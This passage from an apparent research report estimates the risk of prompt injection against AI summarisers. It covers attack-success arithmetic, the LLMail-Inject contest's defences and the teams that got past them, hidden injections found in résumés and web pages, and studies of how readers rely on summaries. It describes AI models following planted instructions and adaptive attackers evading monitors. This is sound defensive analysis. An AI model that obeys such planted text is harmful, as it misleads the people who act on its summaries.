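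Attackers can raise their chance of success by trying repeatedly, just as researchers can raise a reported success rate by counting the best of many attempts. In both cases, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
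| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

A defence that stops 99 percent of attempts gives little protection against someone who can easily send a hundred different emails. A perfect success rate also matters less when the attacker can try repeatedly, because a payload that works 10 percent of the time has a 90 percent chance of working at least once in 22 independent attempts. Reliability matters most when the attacker has only one chance, for instance with an email that the victim will read once before a payment deadline.

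The attempts can also go to different people. An attacker who sends a payload with a 1 percent success rate to 10,000 recipients is nearly certain to succeed at least once and can expect to mislead about 100 summarisers, though each recipient's risk is only 1 percent.

The formula exaggerates the danger if the attempts tend to fail together. Sending the same payload to the same summariser at temperature 0 a hundred times is hardly better than sending it once, so a persistent attacker has to vary the payload. It also assumes that failures cost nothing. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and a 4 percent chance of alerting the defender, who then blocks the attacker for good. However long the attacker continues, the chance of ever succeeding is

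*p* / (*p* + *q*) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04),

or 20 percent, where *q* is the chance of being blocked. Detecting attacks can therefore help even when the detector misses most of them, provided that someone acts on the alarms.

### A contest with adaptive attackers

LLMail-Inject, a contest to attack an AI email assistant, shows how far attackers can get when they know the defences, receive feedback and face no penalty for failing. It had 839 participants, 621 of them in the main phase from December 2024 to February 2025 and the rest in a second phase that ended in April. The table covers the level at which teams had to steal a figure from another email. The success rates are for an assistant running on GPT-4o mini.

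| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average submissions before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier that looks for injections | 60% | 55 |
| Spotlighting, which marks emails as data | 53% | – |
| TaskTracker, which checks the internal state of a model for a change of task | 44% | 165 |
| Second model acting as a judge | 32% | 535 |
| All of them together | 17% | – |

These defences look better when measured per attack than per team. In the main phase, about 24,400 submissions made the assistant send the right message to the right address, and the defences flagged about 21,400 of them, or 88 percent. That is useful protection against an average attack. But almost a third of the teams that tried to get past the judge, the best single defence in the table, eventually did.

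The averages in the last column include only teams that succeeded, and those teams varied widely. For the judge, the standard deviation was 960 submissions, nearly twice the average. If every submission had the same small chance of success, the two numbers would be about equal. Some teams were evidently much better than others or learned faster, so no single value of *p* describes the threat. A company facing skilled attackers can't rely on the average contestant's failure rate.

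People who adapt their attacks can also expose weaknesses that fixed tests miss. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest attacks on models that had not taken part. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, failed in 32 percent of cases, compared with less than 5 percent on older benchmarks. GPT-5 failed in 23 percent of cases, compared with at most 0.2 percent on earlier tests of AI agents. Fewer than 1 percent of all submissions succeeded in the contest's main phase. Rates this high therefore suggest that the researchers mostly replayed attacks that had already worked at least once, so the rates are closer to a worst case than to an average.

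*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) similarly found that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, get past jailbreak and prompt-injection defences in the research literature. The title refers to the attacker's advantage of studying a defence after developers have committed to it.

Adaptive attackers don't always win, however. In the second phase of LLMail-Inject, the organisers strengthened every defence, and no submission got past all of them together on GPT-4o mini. This result counts against the idea that defending a model is pointless, but five weeks without a success don't prove that the combination is secure. The organisers also changed too much at once to show which improvement mattered.

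### From a payload to a loss

For the average, a successful manipulation is only one of four steps. Someone has to plant a payload in a source that people summarise (exposure), the software has to pass it to the model (delivery), the model has to produce the false summary (success), and the reader has to act on it (reliance). If *N* is the number of summaries, the expected number of harmful ones is

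*N* × *e* × *d* × *c* × *h*,

where *e*, *d*, *c* and *h* are the probabilities of exposure, delivery, success and reliance, each calculated for cases that got through the earlier steps. Most laboratory tests fix *e* and *d* at 1, measure *c* and leave out *h*.

Suppose a company's staff use AI to summarise 100,000 emails a month. One email in 10,000 contains a payload, half of the payloads reach the model, all of those succeed, and readers act on a fifth of the false summaries. The company can then expect one harmful summary a month. If the true success rate is only 74 percent, the lower bound for ten independent successes, the figure falls to 0.74. If the success rate is 100 percent but only one email in a million contains a payload, it falls to 0.01. Uncertainty about *c* after a short run of successes can therefore affect the average risk far less than uncertainty about *e*.

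The four probabilities can also affect one another. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on defending AI résumé screening, describes earlier experiments in which hiding self-promotional text in a résumé improved an applicant's ranking when few others did it and the candidates were similar in quality. The advantage collapsed once the practice became widespread, which means greater exposure reduced success. A misleading invoice summary doesn't compete with other invoices in this way, so there is no reason to expect its success to fall as the practice spreads.

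### How common is planted text?

Three studies from 2026 provide evidence on exposure, and their results differ greatly. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that 31 companies in 14 industries had put promotional prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, and that free tools for doing so were available. This establishes that ordinary businesses use such prompts, but the number of companies can't be converted into a probability of exposure without knowing how many such buttons exist and how often people click them.

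With résumés, attacks can be counted as a share of all the documents examined. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1 percent. One of their detectors looked for text that was tiny or matched its background, then used a language model to judge whether it was an attempt at manipulation. The other compared an image of each page with the text that a program extracted from it. The share of résumés with injections had risen noticeably over the previous one to two years, with spikes in 2024, then fell slightly in the most recent year, although the number of injected résumés kept growing.

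At a prevalence of 1 percent, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of clean résumés would produce about half of the reported cases. Zhang and colleagues checked a small sample by hand and found that their detectors' flags were seldom wrong, which makes an error of that size unlikely but doesn't exclude a smaller one.

More than 90 percent of the hidden text consisted of extra skills or invented experience, meant to be read as part of the résumé, and contained no instructions. According to *ResumeShield*, planted qualifications can be more reliable than planted instructions because many screening systems sort a résumé into fields, such as skills and employers, before scoring it. A false skill fits into one of those fields, but a command to the AI may not reach the model.

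Khodayari and Acharya found far less on the open web. Of their roughly 15,300 confirmed instructions, 12,075 came from a general crawl. These were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. The rest came from targeted searches, which can't be used to estimate prevalence. Most of the instructions were not attempts to mislead a reader. Many told an AI to produce garbage, forbade it to reuse personal or copyrighted material, or tried to make a bot reveal itself. Only 1,521 of the 15,300 aimed to manipulate reputations, for example by promoting a product or demanding a positive review.

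The share of résumés with planted text was therefore more than a thousand times the share of web pages with it. Part of the gap is real, since an applicant has a strong motive and a good idea of who will process the résumé. Part comes from what the researchers counted. Khodayari and Acharya searched for known wordings of instructions, so they would miss unfamiliar or non-English ones and any false statement that wasn't an instruction. If Zhang and colleagues had counted only instructions, they would have found a prevalence below 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

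Real payloads also seem to work much less often than those in published demonstrations. Khodayari and Acharya took 100 different instructions from real pages, gave each page to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary. In 5,200 runs, the models followed the planted instruction 81 times, or 1.6 percent. The rate was 3.9 percent for plain text, which doesn't show that the instruction had been hidden, and 1.1 percent or less for the other formats. For two of those formats, the rate was low partly because the pages were so long that models returned errors instead of summaries in 20 and 26 percent of runs.

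Multiplying eight pages per million by 3.9 percent gives about one successful injection per three million pages summarised. This is a rough figure for a crawl, and people don't read pages at random. Planted instructions were less common on the most popular sites, so the figure may be too high for everyday browsing. It is almost no help in estimating the risk to a finance department that receives emails from criminals who have tested their payload beforehand. Gibney's 100 percent and this 1.6 percent are compatible, because he wrote a payload to work on one summariser, while the website owners mostly reused a few stock phrases.

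### Do readers act on what the summary says?

Evidence on people's reliance on AI summaries comes mainly from shopping, and from summaries that nobody had attacked. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary AI summaries of product reviews and news interviews changed the sentiment of the source in 26.42 percent of cases, averaged over the models tested. A language model labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and a case counted as changed if the two labels differed.

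Most changes were mild. A first version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), tested fewer models, reported an overall rate of 21.86 percent, and broke the changes down by direction. In product reviews, the most common shift was from positive to neutral. Summaries turned a negative review into a positive one in only 1.4 to 2.2 percent of cases. Some of the apparent changes may also be labelling errors. If the labelling model mislabelled 5 percent of texts at random, nearly 10 percent of faithful summaries would appear to have changed the sentiment. One of the paper's peer reviewers was also concerned that many texts mix praise and criticism but receive only one label.

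The researchers then tested whether such changes affect decisions. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets and radios. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for those who read the originals. The difference is 32 percentage points, so summary readers were about 60 percent more likely to say they would buy, not 32 percent more likely, as the paper's abstract says. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* adds that participants would pay 4.5 percent more for products with positively reframed summaries.

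For this experiment, the researchers chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. The 32-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of how an average summary affects its reader, but a better guide to the effect of an attack, because an attacker would also choose an extreme change. If a quarter of summaries change the sentiment of their source without an attacker's involvement, ordinary errors probably distort many more summaries than attackers do, although attackers can choose which fact to change and who profits from it.

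In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a manipulated summary. They took Amazon's AI summaries for four products and reversed the judgements by hand, so that a camera with fast autofocus, for example, became one with slow autofocus. The 278 participants first rated each product from its description, then saw the summary and four customer reviews one after the other, rating the product again after each. On average, the summary moved their attitude 0.64 points in its own direction on a five-point scale. But in about half of cases the rating didn't change, and when the summary contradicted the reviews, the reviews had more influence.

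The summary's direction and position both mattered. The table gives the average shift in attitude towards the summary, calculated from the researchers' statistical model for a participant with an average earlier rating.

| Summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Positive | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

Positive summaries may have had less effect partly because the sellers' descriptions had already made a good impression, which left less room for improvement. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even when the summaries had influenced them more. Asking people how much they trust AI summaries therefore probably understates how much they rely on them.

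These results don't provide a value of *h* for invoices. Someone who says they would buy a dog leash for a friend risks no money, whereas a company may check an invoice against its own order before paying. The experiment also showed everyone the reviews, which could correct a false first impression, but people who use an email summariser to avoid reading their email may never open the message that contradicts the summary.
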